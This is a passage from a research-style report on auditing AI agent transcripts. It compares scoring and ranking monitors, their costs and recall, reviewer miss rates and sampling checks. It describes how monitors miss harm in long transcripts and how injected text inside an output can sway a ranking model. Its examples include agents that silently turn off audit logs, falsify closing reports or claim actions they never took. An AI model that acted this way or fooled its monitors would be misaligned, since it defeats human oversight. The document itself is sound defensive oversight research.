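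If the judge gives a harmful output a 3, the output is left out of the list and the ranker cannot correct the mistake. Including outputs that scored 5 would catch some harmful ones that narrowly missed the cutoff. When a harmful output gets a very low score, the ranker is more likely to make the same mistake as the judge, particularly if both come from the same company.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used a similar pipeline in *PatchBench* to build a dataset of clear examples of models giving dangerous help. They started with 122,512 answers from eight open models, and a classifier kept the 6,380 that were unsafe and did what the user had asked. A language model then compared random pairs of answers from the same model, at least 50 times per answer, to produce an Elo ranking. People read the top 200 answers for each model and kept the best 50.

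This shows that such a pipeline is practical, though it was used on single answers, not transcripts. Canesse and colleagues did not try sorting by score, so their results don't show whether ranking found more harm than scoring would have. Their task was also easier than that of an auditor looking for every serious case, because they needed only 50 good examples per model and could miss many others without a problem.

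### When one queue mixes several kinds of harm

A single ranking can let one type of harm crowd out another. Suppose reviewers can read 200 outputs a week, and this week's flagged outputs include 300 that leak a password and 20 in which an agent lied about its work. If the ranker always puts leaked passwords above lies, the reviewers will read 200 password leaks and none of the lies.

A single overall score has the same problem if the judge gives passwords an 8 and lies a 6, but it is easier to fix because the judge can return a separate grade for each kind of harm in one call. The developer can then reserve, say, 150 places for passwords and 50 for lies, which is enough to read all 20 lies. Each kind of harm also needs its own threshold, since the judges in Apollo Research's study graded unwanted deletions more accurately than ignored instructions. A ranker would need a separate order for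 each kind of harm, which is expensive for the whole queue but practical for a few hundred outputs near each cut-off.

*PatchBench* shows how hard a mixed ranking is to interpret. Cyber attacks make up 58% of the final examples from Llama-3.1-8B, while crime, fraud and abuse make up 54% of those from Qwen2.5-3B. The ranking alone can't show whether the two models fail in different ways, the language model that compared the answers treated some kinds of harm as worse than others, or both.

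The ranker's instructions have to name the harm. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose the better of two medical answers and also rated both for safety. In 46% of 5,162 votes, the answer they preferred was no safer than the other by their own ratings. A ranker asked only for the "worst" transcripts could likewise rank clumsy work above dangerous work.

### Which method suits which audit?

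| Audit task | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Alert staff soon after an agent acts | Separate scores with a threshold |
| Check whether harm is rising from month to month | Separate scores from an unchanged judge |
| Choose 200 of this week's 10,000 outputs | Separate scores, then lists for those near the cut-off |
| Review many runs of the same task | Lists or pairs made up of those runs |
| Collect the clearest examples of one known behaviour | A classifier or score, then lists or pairs |

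Lists may help most with the fourth task. Developers often run an agent on the same task dozens of times in evaluations and training. If nine runs repair the code and the tenth edits the test, the difference is easy to see when the runs are side by side. Random batching would usually separate those runs, so the developer should group them by task before ranking.

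## Can long agent transcripts be ranked in batches?

Ten runs of the same task are easy to compare only when they are short, and reranking research has mostly used short texts. *Compress-then-Rank* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked web passages that averaged 96 tokens, whereas an agent transcript can run to tens or hundreds of thousands. Current models accept ten moderately long transcripts in one prompt, but ranking a whole queue this way is expensive with a strong model, and rankers probably overlook more in such long prompts. It makes more sense to have a cheap model read everything first and then to rank short extracts from the leading candidates, although an extract may omit the harmful action.

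### What full transcripts would cost

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 transcripts in a week, averaging 30,000 tokens each. The ranker reads every transcript once per trial, so one trial takes 3 billion input tokens and ten trials take 30 billion. On OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $8 per million input tokens. OpenAI charges $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model. OpenAI halves both rates for work that can wait, as an audit usually can.

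| Ranker | One trial | Ten trials | Ten trials at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $300 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $24,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same $8 rate. If half of the transcripts go on to each later round, all these figures double. Output adds little to the cost, since ten trials in batches of ten take 100,000 calls, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning from Astra in each would add $4,000 at half price.

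Ten transcripts make a prompt of 300,000 tokens. This fits within the 1.05 million that GPT-6 Astra accepts, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page doubles the input price of the whole request once it passes 272,000. Nine transcripts would leave 2,000 tokens for the instructions before the higher price applies. An earlier OpenAI list also doubled Luna's input price for long prompts. The newer lists have no column for long-prompt prices, and Anthropic's rate card for its 5.1 models has one price for every length, so a developer should check whether long prompts cost more before choosing a batch size.

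Caching widens the price gap between ranking and scoring. When a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for the repeated part instead of $8. Shuffled batches rarely begin with the same text, so a transcript's share of ten trials costs the full $2.40. Having a judge read the same transcript ten times costs $0.30 for the first call, including a fee for storing the text, and about a cent for each of the others, or $0.41 in total. The developer could use each call to ask about a different kind of harm.

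With Luna, then, ranking everything is affordable. The more serious doubt is whether any ranker can do the job well at this length.

### Models miss more in long prompts

Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), put 800,000 tokens of harmless activity in front of coding-agent transcripts from a monitoring benchmark. Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed dangerous actions two to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. In a batch of ten, nine harmless transcripts might similarly cause a ranker to miss a dangerous one, although the labels between transcripts may help it keep track of which one it is reading.

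Martin and Roger also note that coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, so an average of 30,000 is a modest assumption. Only two transcripts of 500,000 tokens would fit in GPT-6 Astra's prompt.

Transcript length may become a problem at as few as 30,000 tokens. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened transcripts of a test in which an agent makes bank transfers. Beyond that length, standard monitors gave the harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores on average than the malicious ones. Choosing transcripts to audit by those scores would probably be worse than choosing at random. The test covered a single task and used artificial padding, so the 30,000 figure won't hold everywhere.

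Models also differ widely in how well they handle long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on applying a rule to pairs of agent transcripts, which ranged from two to 64 turns. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-transcript results did not predict the drop. A developer therefore has to test its own ranker on transcripts as long as those it will be used on. One simple test is to rank a known harmful transcript with two, five and then ten others, many times over, and check whether the share of the others ranked below it falls as the batch grows.

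### Smaller batches

Batches of three would cut the prompt to 90,000 tokens, but they wouldn't reduce the total tokens per trial, because the ranker still reads each transcript once. A transcript is compared with nine others in a batch of ten and only two in a batch of three. Ten trials in batches of ten give each transcript 90 comparisons, and matching that in batches of three would take 45 trials and 135 billion tokens. Batches of three are at less of a disadvantage if most errors come from misreading a transcript, because one misreading spoils all of that transcript's comparisons in the batch.

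Transcripts vary in length, so a program might fill each prompt up to a token limit, with two long transcripts in one batch and 12 short ones in another. Positions in batches of different sizes aren't comparable, so the program should calculate the share of the other transcripts in a batch that each transcript outranked, then average its shares across batches.

### Rerankers for long lists

In *LongRanker*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to rank 100 web passages in a single call. Language models use each token's position in the prompt, and they do worse at positions beyond those used in training. LongRanker avoids such high positions by giving each token two numbers, one for its document and one for its place within that document. It scored 0.736 nDCG@10 on a standard set of web queries, about the same as RankZephyr (0.734), a sliding-window ranker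 nearly five times its size.

LongRanker's list has 100 passages, but each is cut to 150 tokens, so the whole list takes about 15,000 tokens, or half of one transcript. Cutting a transcript to 150 tokens would leave 0.5% of it.

LongRanker also depends on a good starting order. When processing a passage, the model can attend only to the query, the passage itself and the first 20 passages in BM25's order. nDCG@10 fell to 0.680 when Zhou and colleagues let it attend to all earlier passages, and was 0.698 when it could attend to no other passage. In a shuffled queue of transcripts, the first 20 would be an arbitrary group, and this test gives no reason to think that comparing all the transcripts with one another would help.

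Ordinary models with long context windows did poorly on the same 100 passages. Qwen2.5-7B, which accepts 128,000 tokens, scored 0.583, against 0.506 for BM25. The 1.5-billion-parameter version matched BM25's score to four digits on two sets of queries, so it presumably left the passages in the order BM25 had put them. Training on rankings from a stronger model raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 0.740. Today's best models are far more capable, but these results show that a model can accept a long list without being able to rank it.

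### Compressed transcripts

Zhi and colleagues instead shorten the documents with a compressor model, which turns each passage into eight vectors (lists of numbers) that take up as much of the ranker's input as eight tokens. The compressor first learns to produce vectors from which a language model can restore and continue the passage, then trains with the ranker on about 242,000 ranking examples. A program can compute the vectors once and reuse them in every trial, so the method would suit repeated shuffling well.

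Compression cut the passage tokens by 92% on web passages and 98% on scientific papers about Covid, and the rankings improved. The nDCG@10 was 0.791 on the web passages and 0.822 on the Covid papers, against 0.720 and 0.778 for a ranker given the text itself. Zhi and colleagues report some of their largest gains on long documents, including 51% on Robust04, a collection of news articles averaging about 1,000 tokens. But the text ranker did unusually badly there, scoring 0.395, below BM25's 0.407. Zhou and colleagues list another ranker based on the same family of models at 0.547 on that collection, and the gain over that ranker is only 9%. The compressor also used only the first 500 tokens of each document, about half of an average article.

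Eight vectors are surely too few for 30,000 tokens of agent activity. A developer could instead split the transcript into 60 pieces of 500 tokens and compress each piece into eight vectors, for a total of 480. Ten transcripts would then take up 4,800 positions in the prompt instead of 300,000.

Training the compressor is the harder problem. It learns to keep what helps the ranker and drop the rest, and one trained on web searches wouldn't have been trained to keep the single command that turned off a server's logs. Training it for audits would require many thousands of examples of harmful transcripts, most of them synthetic, and it might still drop evidence of any kind of harm missing from those examples. People couldn't detect the omission by looking at the vectors.

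### Summaries

People can at least read a summary, and Luna could write a 300-token summary of each of the 100,000 transcripts for about $160 in total at half price. Ranking the summaries with GPT-6.2 Astra, using ten trials per round and keeping half of the summaries after each round, would take about 600 million tokens and cost $2,400. The same procedure on full transcripts would cost $240,000. SiftRank's main test also ranked summaries, though each covered a single function.

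Suppose an agent needs 300 steps to move a database, and at step 212 it turns off the audit log because the log slows the job down. A 300-token summary has room for perhaps a dozen facts. It might accurately describe how the agent moved the database, repaired two failed imports and confirmed that every record had arrived, but omit the change to the audit log. A ranker that saw only this summary would put the transcript near the bottom in every trial. Asking the model to list possible violations first, instead of summarising neutrally, should help with the kinds of harm that the developer thought to describe.

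Zhi and colleagues measured what summaries cost in search by giving the same ranker either the passages or summaries of them.

| Ranker's input | Web passages: tokens each | nDCG@10 | Covid papers: tokens each | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 96 | 0.720 | 400 | 0.778 |
| Summary | 60 | 0.705 | 97 | 0.739 |
| Title | 7 | 0.454 | 26 | 0.754 |

Removing three quarters of the text of the Covid papers lowered the ranking score by about 0.04, but a 300-token summary removes 99% of a transcript. Evidence of harm is also easier to lose than evidence of relevance, because a paper about vaccines mentions them throughout, while an agent may turn off a log in one line. Titles did surprisingly well on the Covid papers. The nearest thing to a title in a transcript is the agent's closing report, which is the part a deceptive agent is most likely to falsify.

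No published figure seems to exist for how often summaries of agent transcripts omit the harmful action. A developer could get one by summarising 100 transcripts with known attacks and counting the summaries that leave the attack out. Studies of agents that work from shortened histories give a looser indication. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of steps cut an agent's odds of success by about 36% when it had its full history, and by about 50% when it had a compressed one. Those figures don't apply directly to ranking transcripts, because acting on a history is a different task from judging it.

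Summaries can also describe harm that never happened. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, describes cases in which an automatic evaluator's summary included actions the agent had not taken, and later stages of the evaluation repeated the error. The study's checking procedure first compares the described actions with the agent's screenshots, then considers whether they were harmful. In an audit, an invented action wastes a reviewer's time, which is less serious than missing a harmful action unless it happens often.

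### Segments

A model can read every step without a long prompt if a program cuts each transcript into segments. The judge or ranker treats each segment as a separate item, and the transcript takes the grade or position of its worst segment. A batch of ten 3,000-token segments is only 30,000 tokens long. The price per trial stays about the same because the model still reads all 3 billion tokens.

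Martin and Roger's results suggest that shorter pieces should help, though they tried a simpler remedy. They repeated the instructions at intervals through the transcript, which recovered part of the loss.

Judging each transcript by its worst segment makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged, because each extra segment is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, it will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of harmless transcripts with ten segments. A transcript of 500,000 tokens has 167 segments, and the judge will flag 81% of harmless transcripts of that length. The developer can correct for this by comparing each transcript with others of similar length.

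Some harm also can't be seen in any single segment. An agent might copy a file of passwords for a good reason in the second segment, then upload a folder containing that file in the ninth. Starting each segment with the task and a running list of earlier notable actions would make this easier to catch. Yang and colleagues propose something similar, a two-stage monitor that keeps a ledger and splits one hard judgement into smaller ones.

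Segments are also better material for a ranker than summaries. The judge can return the numbers of the most suspicious steps, and a program can copy those steps word for word. The ranker then compares short extracts that contain only what happened, although it will still miss the harm if the judge picks the wrong steps.

### Every stage loses some cases

Each of these shortcuts adds a stage that can permanently drop harmful outputs. If a first-stage filter keeps 90% of harmful outputs and the ranker brings 80% of those to the reviewers, overall recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Even a perfect ranker would reach only 90%. Adding a summary step that preserves evidence of the harm in 85% of cases lowers overall recall from 72% to about 61%.

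The ranker's 80% has to be measured on harmful outputs that passed the filter. If a developer instead tests the ranker alone on all kinds of harmful outputs and gets 80%, the combined recall could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how many of the same outputs the filter and the ranker miss. It is highest when the filter drops only harmful outputs that the ranker would have missed anyway.

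A developer can test the filter with synthetic attacks like those GovAI describes. If the filter keeps 90 of 100 planted transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 82% to 95%.

### A pipeline for about $1,200 a week

Take the same 100,000 transcripts and suppose reviewers can read 200. All prices below are OpenAI's half-price rates.

| Stage | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
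| GPT-6 Luna scores a million segments | 3.5 billion | $200 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra scores the 5,000 worst transcripts in full | 150 million | $800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra ranks extracts from 1,000 of them | 40 million | $200 |

Luna gets segments of 3,000 tokens, each with 500 tokens of instructions and context, and writes 100 tokens about each. Astra then reads the top 5% of transcripts from start to finish, so it can connect actions in different segments. It writes 2,000 tokens on each transcript, including the numbers of the most suspicious steps. In the last stage, Astra ranks 2,000-token extracts from only the 1,000 transcripts with scores nearest the cut-off. It ranks them in batches of ten, with ten trials a round, keeping half each time and writing 1,000 tokens per call.

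If we guess that Luna's scores put 90% of the harmful transcripts in the top 5%, and that the two later stages bring 80% of those to a reviewer, the estimated recall is again 72%.

The models would cost less than the reviewers. Reading 200 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, or $3,300 at an assumed $100 an hour, so a better first stage could be worth paying for. Running that stage with GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, instead of Luna would cost about $4,000 in total. If that raised the first stage's recall from 90% to 95%, overall recall would rise to 76%.

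With transcripts of 500,000 tokens, the bill would be about $14,000, three quarters of it for having Astra read 5,000 transcripts in full. Models also miss the most in such long prompts, so at that length Astra should read only the flagged segments and the steps around them.

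## How many rare harmful outputs would reach a reviewer?

Suppose a developer has 100,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, and reviewers can read 500. If they pick at random, they will find 0.1 harmful outputs on average, and none nine times out of ten. A good ranker finds far more, but how many depends on the top 0.5% of its ranking, which the usual accuracy figures barely measure.

### From AUROC to a number of outputs

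To turn an AUROC into a count, we have to assume something about how the scores are spread. Assume that the scores of harmless and harmful outputs follow bell curves of the same width, with the centre of the harmful curve δ standard deviations higher. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) derive the formula for this case:

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two randomly drawn scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score alone.

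An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a δ of 2.33. Almost all the outputs are harmless, so the cutoff for the top 500 is roughly the score that 0.5% of harmless outputs exceed, which is 2.58 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. This cutoff is 0.25 standard deviations above the centre of the harmful curve, so 40% of the harmful outputs score above it (Φ(−0.25)). The reviewers would therefore get about 8 of the 20 harmful outputs.

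| AUROC | δ | Share of harmful outputs in the top 500 | Expected number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 22% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 40% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 76% | 15 |

Reviewers would catch few additional harmful outputs by reading more. With an AUROC of 0.95, reading another 500 outputs would catch only two more harmful ones, and catching 15 in total would take about 5,000 readings.

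Real scores may not follow bell curves, and if they don't, rankers with the same AUROC can send reviewers very different numbers of harmful outputs. A ranker that puts 18 harmful outputs at the very top and two at the very bottom has an AUROC of 0.90. So does one that puts all 20 at around 10,000th place, but then the reviewers see none of them.

Gulati and Wunder explain why AUROC hides this difference. If π is the base rate, then

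average recall over all budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC.

The average covers every budget from reading nothing to reading everything, and at a base rate of 0.02% it is almost exactly the AUROC. Budgets of 500 or less make up only 0.5% of that range, so a ranker that finds nothing within those budgets loses at most 0.005 of AUROC. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also warns that even a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 may have learned some other feature that the malicious test examples happen to share, rather than how to identify malicious content.

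### Probes and judges at the same budget

Gulati and Wunder therefore compared two scores at fixed review budgets. Three open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), then judged their own answers. One score was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Gulati and Wunder then used each score to pick the 5% of answers most likely to be wrong.

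| Model and problems | Share of answers wrong | AUROC, judge | AUROC, probe | Errors caught, judge | Errors caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 16% | 17% |
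| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8% | 10% |

With Qwen on GSM8K, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC, but the probe caught more errors. The figures for MATH are low partly because so many answers were wrong. When half of the answers are wrong, reviewing 5% of all answers can catch at most about 10% of the errors, and Llama's probe caught almost exactly that share.

The probe's lead shrank as the review budget grew. With 10% of outputs reviewed, it still caught more errors in all six cases, but only four of the differences were statistically significant. At 20%, it had no clear lead with Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K.

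A probe would be harder to build for an audit. Gulati and Wunder trained theirs on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, from the same model and kind of problem. When they trained it on one problem set and tested it on the other, it did worse than the judge in five of six cases, although the numerical precision and the limit on answer length also changed. A developer with 20 harmful outputs in 100,000 would have to train mostly on synthetic examples, and the probe might transfer as badly to real ones.

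In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) ran a similar comparison on transcripts from customer-service agents. The study compared how well a simple classifier based on word counts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge found false successes, where the agent reports an action, such as issuing a refund, but the database shows otherwise. When each flagged 5% of transcripts, the classifier caught 51% of the false successes and the judge caught 6%.

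This comparison favors the classifier. The reported recall and precision imply that about 7% of the classifier's transcripts were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 5% of its set could have caught only about 11% of the false successes. The classifier's figures also fit its AUROC of 0.94 on a random split better than its 0.83 on new tasks, and in the random split the same tasks appear in training and testing. If both had faced new tasks with 7% false successes, the bell-curve formula suggests that the classifier would have caught about 30% and the judge about 12%. A trained classifier still looks like the better first-stage filter for this kind of failure, but by much less than Advani reports.

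### Why the top of the list cannot show how much harm there is

If the reviewers find eight harmful outputs among the 500 they read, the other 99,500 could contain 12 more, or 1,200. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that verdicts on the reviewed outputs alone cannot put any useful limit on this number. The reviewers could read the same 500 outputs and reach the same verdicts in a week when all the unread outputs are harmless and in a week when they are all harmful. Their evidence would be identical, so any limit they can rely on has to allow for 99,500 harmful outputs among those they didn't read.

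The developer might instead count how many outputs a judge flags and correct for its known error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which is about agents that handle customers' transactions, argues that developers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality they report. The standard correction is

harmful share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

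This estimate is very fragile when harm is rare. A judge that detects 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 1,018 of the 100,000, and the formula will correctly give 20 harmful outputs. If the false-alarm rate rises unnoticed to 1.1%, the judge will flag about 1,118, and the formula will give 132.

Error rates vary from one set of transcripts to another. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had succeeded. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of transcripts, but 18% to 48% among the longest. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's success rate with the same two error rates. The corrected rates were wrong by up to 25 percentage points and did not put the agents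 in the right order in any of 250 runs.

Their remedy is to have people read a random sample in which every output has a known chance of selection. In its simplest form, a harmful output that had a 1% chance of selection counts as 100. Ameur and colleagues use a more precise version, which starts from a predicted chance of harm m for every output and corrects it wherever a person has read the output:

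estimate = average of [m + (R/φ)(Y − m)].

R is 1 if someone read the output and 0 otherwise, φ is the chance of selection, and Y is the reader's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as no output's own verdict helped to make its prediction. Better predictions only make the estimate less noisy. In the simulation this brought the bias below 0.3 points.

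The developer in the example could read the top 400 outputs, a random 50 of the next 5,000, and a random 50 of the remaining 94,600. With an AUROC of 0.95, reading the top 400 instead of the top 500 would catch about 0.6 fewer harmful outputs a week. The middle band of 5,000 would contain about eight harmful outputs, and a reviewer reading 50 outputs from it each week would find one roughly every 13 weeks. The weekly estimate for that band would usually be zero, but a single find would make it 100. Over a year, the reviewer would find about four, enough for a rough average.

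Checking the results every week also makes ordinary 95% confidence intervals unreliable, because they are designed for one look at the data. In 200 simulated audits that Ameur and colleagues checked after each of 3,000 transcripts, these intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of the audits. With a method designed for repeated checks, the figure was 99.5%, but the intervals were wider. The method assumes that the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same, which is doubtful for a developer that updates its agents every few weeks.

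### How much 300 clean readings show

Suppose reviewers read 300 random outputs from below the cutoff and find no harm. If a share p of the unread outputs were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. More generally, if reviewers read n random outputs and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n for the harmful share.

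One percent of 99,500 is 995 outputs, about 50 times the number of harmful outputs in the whole collection. The guaranteed recall would be only 8 out of 1,003, or 0.8%. If 12 harmful outputs are below the cutoff, a sample of 300 will contain none of them 96% of the time, so a clean sample is almost no evidence about whether they exist.

Reading a larger sample lowers the limit slowly. About 3,000 readings that found no harm would bring it down to 98 harmful outputs, and ruling out more than 12 would take about 22,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that to rule out m missed items among N unread ones, any valid audit needs a number of readings that grows in proportion to N/m. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item based on earlier readings and knows the verdict on everything above the cutoff.

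A random sample of this size would therefore probably reveal that a ranker had missed a thousand harmful outputs, which could happen if an agent had learned a new harmful behavior. But it can't confirm that the ranker missed only a few.

### Lessons from legal discovery

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years, because each side in a lawsuit may have to find the relevant documents among millions. In technology-assisted review, a classifier learns from documents that people have marked as relevant or not, ranks the rest, and often keeps learning as the review goes on. When the reviewers stop, they have to show that they haven't missed too many relevant documents.

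*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) divides stopping rules into three groups. Sample-based rules estimate recall from a random sample, which gives a statistical guarantee but is too expensive in many settings. Interventional rules change how the software picks documents so that the review yields an estimate of recall. Heuristic rules rely on signs such as a batch with few relevant documents.

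Heuristic stopping rules would work badly in the example. With an AUROC of 0.95, the last 100 of the 500 outputs read contain 0.6 harmful ones on average, and more than half the time they contain none. A team that stopped after an empty batch would often leave 12 harmful outputs unread.

In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) analyse the Target rule. Staff collect ten relevant documents by random sampling, and the review continues until reviewers have found all ten. If the review had reached less than 74% of the relevant documents, it would have less than a 5% chance of including all ten, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Guaranteeing 80% recall with the same confidence takes 14 documents. With a sample of 30, reviewers can stop after finding 28 and still meet the 80% guarantee, which often saves more work than the larger sample adds.

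At a base rate of 0.02%, a reviewer would have to read about 70,000 randomly sampled outputs to find 14 harmful ones, so an audit can't use this rule with real cases.

Lawyers also test the documents they don't plan to review. An elusion test estimates the share of these that are relevant, called the elusion, from a random sample like the 300 readings above. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of legal-discovery professionals, notes that these tests are replacing older methods, partly because relevant documents are often too rare for a random sample of the whole collection to give useful estimates.

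Repeating the test makes it misleading. A common practice is to accept the review if the sample is clean, and otherwise resume it and test again later. Lewis and colleagues point out that such a review tends to end when a sample is clean by chance. If 1% of the discarded outputs are harmful, a sample of 300 will be clean 5% of the time, but at least one of ten such samples will be clean 40% of the time. A similar problem arises if the developer improves the filter after seeing the sample's results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample to certify the new version.

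An elusion test also misses relevant documents that people read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall and recommends sampling the reviewed ones too.

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) show how large this effect can be by reanalysing a law firm's comparison of two tools on 45,004 documents about opioids. The firm had reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. But junior lawyers had checked the older tool's selections and rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert considered relevant. Without that check, the older tool's recall was 97%. When the lawyers' decisions were applied to both tools, recall was about 60% for the AI tool and 64% for the older one.

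Most of the apparent difference between the tools came from differences between the reviewers. The expert also rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had marked as relevant, so the junior lawyers were not necessarily careless. A developer comparing two rankers should have the same people read both queues with the same instructions.

### Planted test cases

Planted cases can also help a developer estimate how many real harmful outputs there are. If 40 of 100 planted cases reach the queue, estimated recall on this type of case is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. If reviewers also find eight real harmful outputs, 40% recall suggests that there were 20 in total.

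That estimate is accurate only to the extent that the planted cases resemble real ones, so GovAI wants evidence that they do. If the planted cases are more blatant than the real ones, 80 of them might reach the queue. The developer would then estimate that there were only ten real harmful outputs and conclude that the ranker had missed two instead of 12. Planted cases also can't measure recall for a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant. If the developer tunes the ranker's prompt until the planted cases rank well, the ranker may recognise those cases without being any better at finding real ones, so each new version needs new test cases.

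Forty planted cases would also use up 8% of the 500 readings. To test only the ranker, the developer can record where the planted cases rank and remove them before anyone starts reading, or leave a few in to test the readers too.

### Do people notice rare harm?

Reviewers still have to recognise the harmful outputs that reach them. The closest evidence comes from visual search, where people look for targets such as a tumour in a scan or a weapon in a bag. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note that making targets rare can raise the share of targets people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Their meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications found that people could distinguish targets from other items about equally well whether targets were common or rare. But when targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before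 reporting one.

Experience doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. But it doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which rarity did not increase misses, possibly because the task was easy. Small studies in the meta-analysis tended to show larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

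Reading a transcript is different from scanning an image, so these miss rates are only a rough guide. In most of the studies, rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images. In the example, 8 of the 500 outputs that the ranker sends to reviewers are harmful, or 1.6%. That is 80 times the rate in the whole collection but slightly below the usual range in the experiments. If reviewers missed 30% of the 8 harmful outputs, they would catch 5.6.

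Misses also weaken the random checks, because the rule of three assumes that readers never overlook harm. If they recognise only 70% of harmful outputs and find none in 300 readings, there could still be about 1,400 harmful outputs below the cutoff instead of 995. Readers who know that outputs come from below the cutoff will probably expect no harm and miss more of it. Mixing the random sample into the ranked queue, without labels, should make them read both equally carefully.

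Nobody appears to have tested how seeing an output's rank affects a person's verdict, but research on visual search suggests that expectations matter. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many targets instead of too few. A reviewer who sees that an output ranks 480th out of 500 may be too quick to clear it, and one who sees that it ranks first may be too quick to call it harmful. If the reviewers are going to read all 500 anyway, the developer can hide the ranks and shuffle the queue. Shuffling delays finding the worst cases, so it may be better to read the top 50 on the first day and shuffle the rest.

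Few ways to reduce these misses have worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. An audit could try this by starting each session with a short practice set of planted cases. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

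Having two people read each output would halve the number the developer in the example can cover, from 500 to 250. With an AUROC of 0.95, the top 250 outputs contain about 6.3 harmful ones. If each reader misses 30% of the harmful outputs and their misses are independent, the pair will catch 5.7, almost the same as the 5.6 that single readers catch in the top 500. Double reading is worthwhile only if individual readers miss more than about 30%, and the threshold is higher if both tend to overlook the same outputs.

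## What happens when an output is written to sway the ranker?

A ranker can overlook harm by accident or because the writer of an output caused it to. The ranker receives its instructions, a description of the behaviour sought and about ten outputs in a single prompt. Labels show where each output begins, but the model receives the labels, instructions and outputs as one sequence of tokens and has to work out which sentences are instructions and which are material to rank. Injected text exploits this by addressing the ranker from inside an output.

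*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses that can let a document sway the ranker. The model may fail to distinguish the document's text from its own instructions, or it may depart from its original criteria when the document contains conflicting instructions. A judge that scores one output at a time has the same weaknesses.

Agent transcripts probably make the confusion worse, because they are full of instructions, such as user requests, code comments and notes for reviewers. The agent doesn't write all of this text. If it opens a web page that contains injected text, that text also enters the transcript.

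### How often does injected text work?

Qian and colleagues had a model rank four passages from a web search benchmark. They then added text to a passage that had not come first and had the model rank the four again. The attempt succeeded if the altered passage moved to the top. Some of the added text was meant to replace the ranking task with a different one, and the rest was meant to keep the task but change what counted as relevant.

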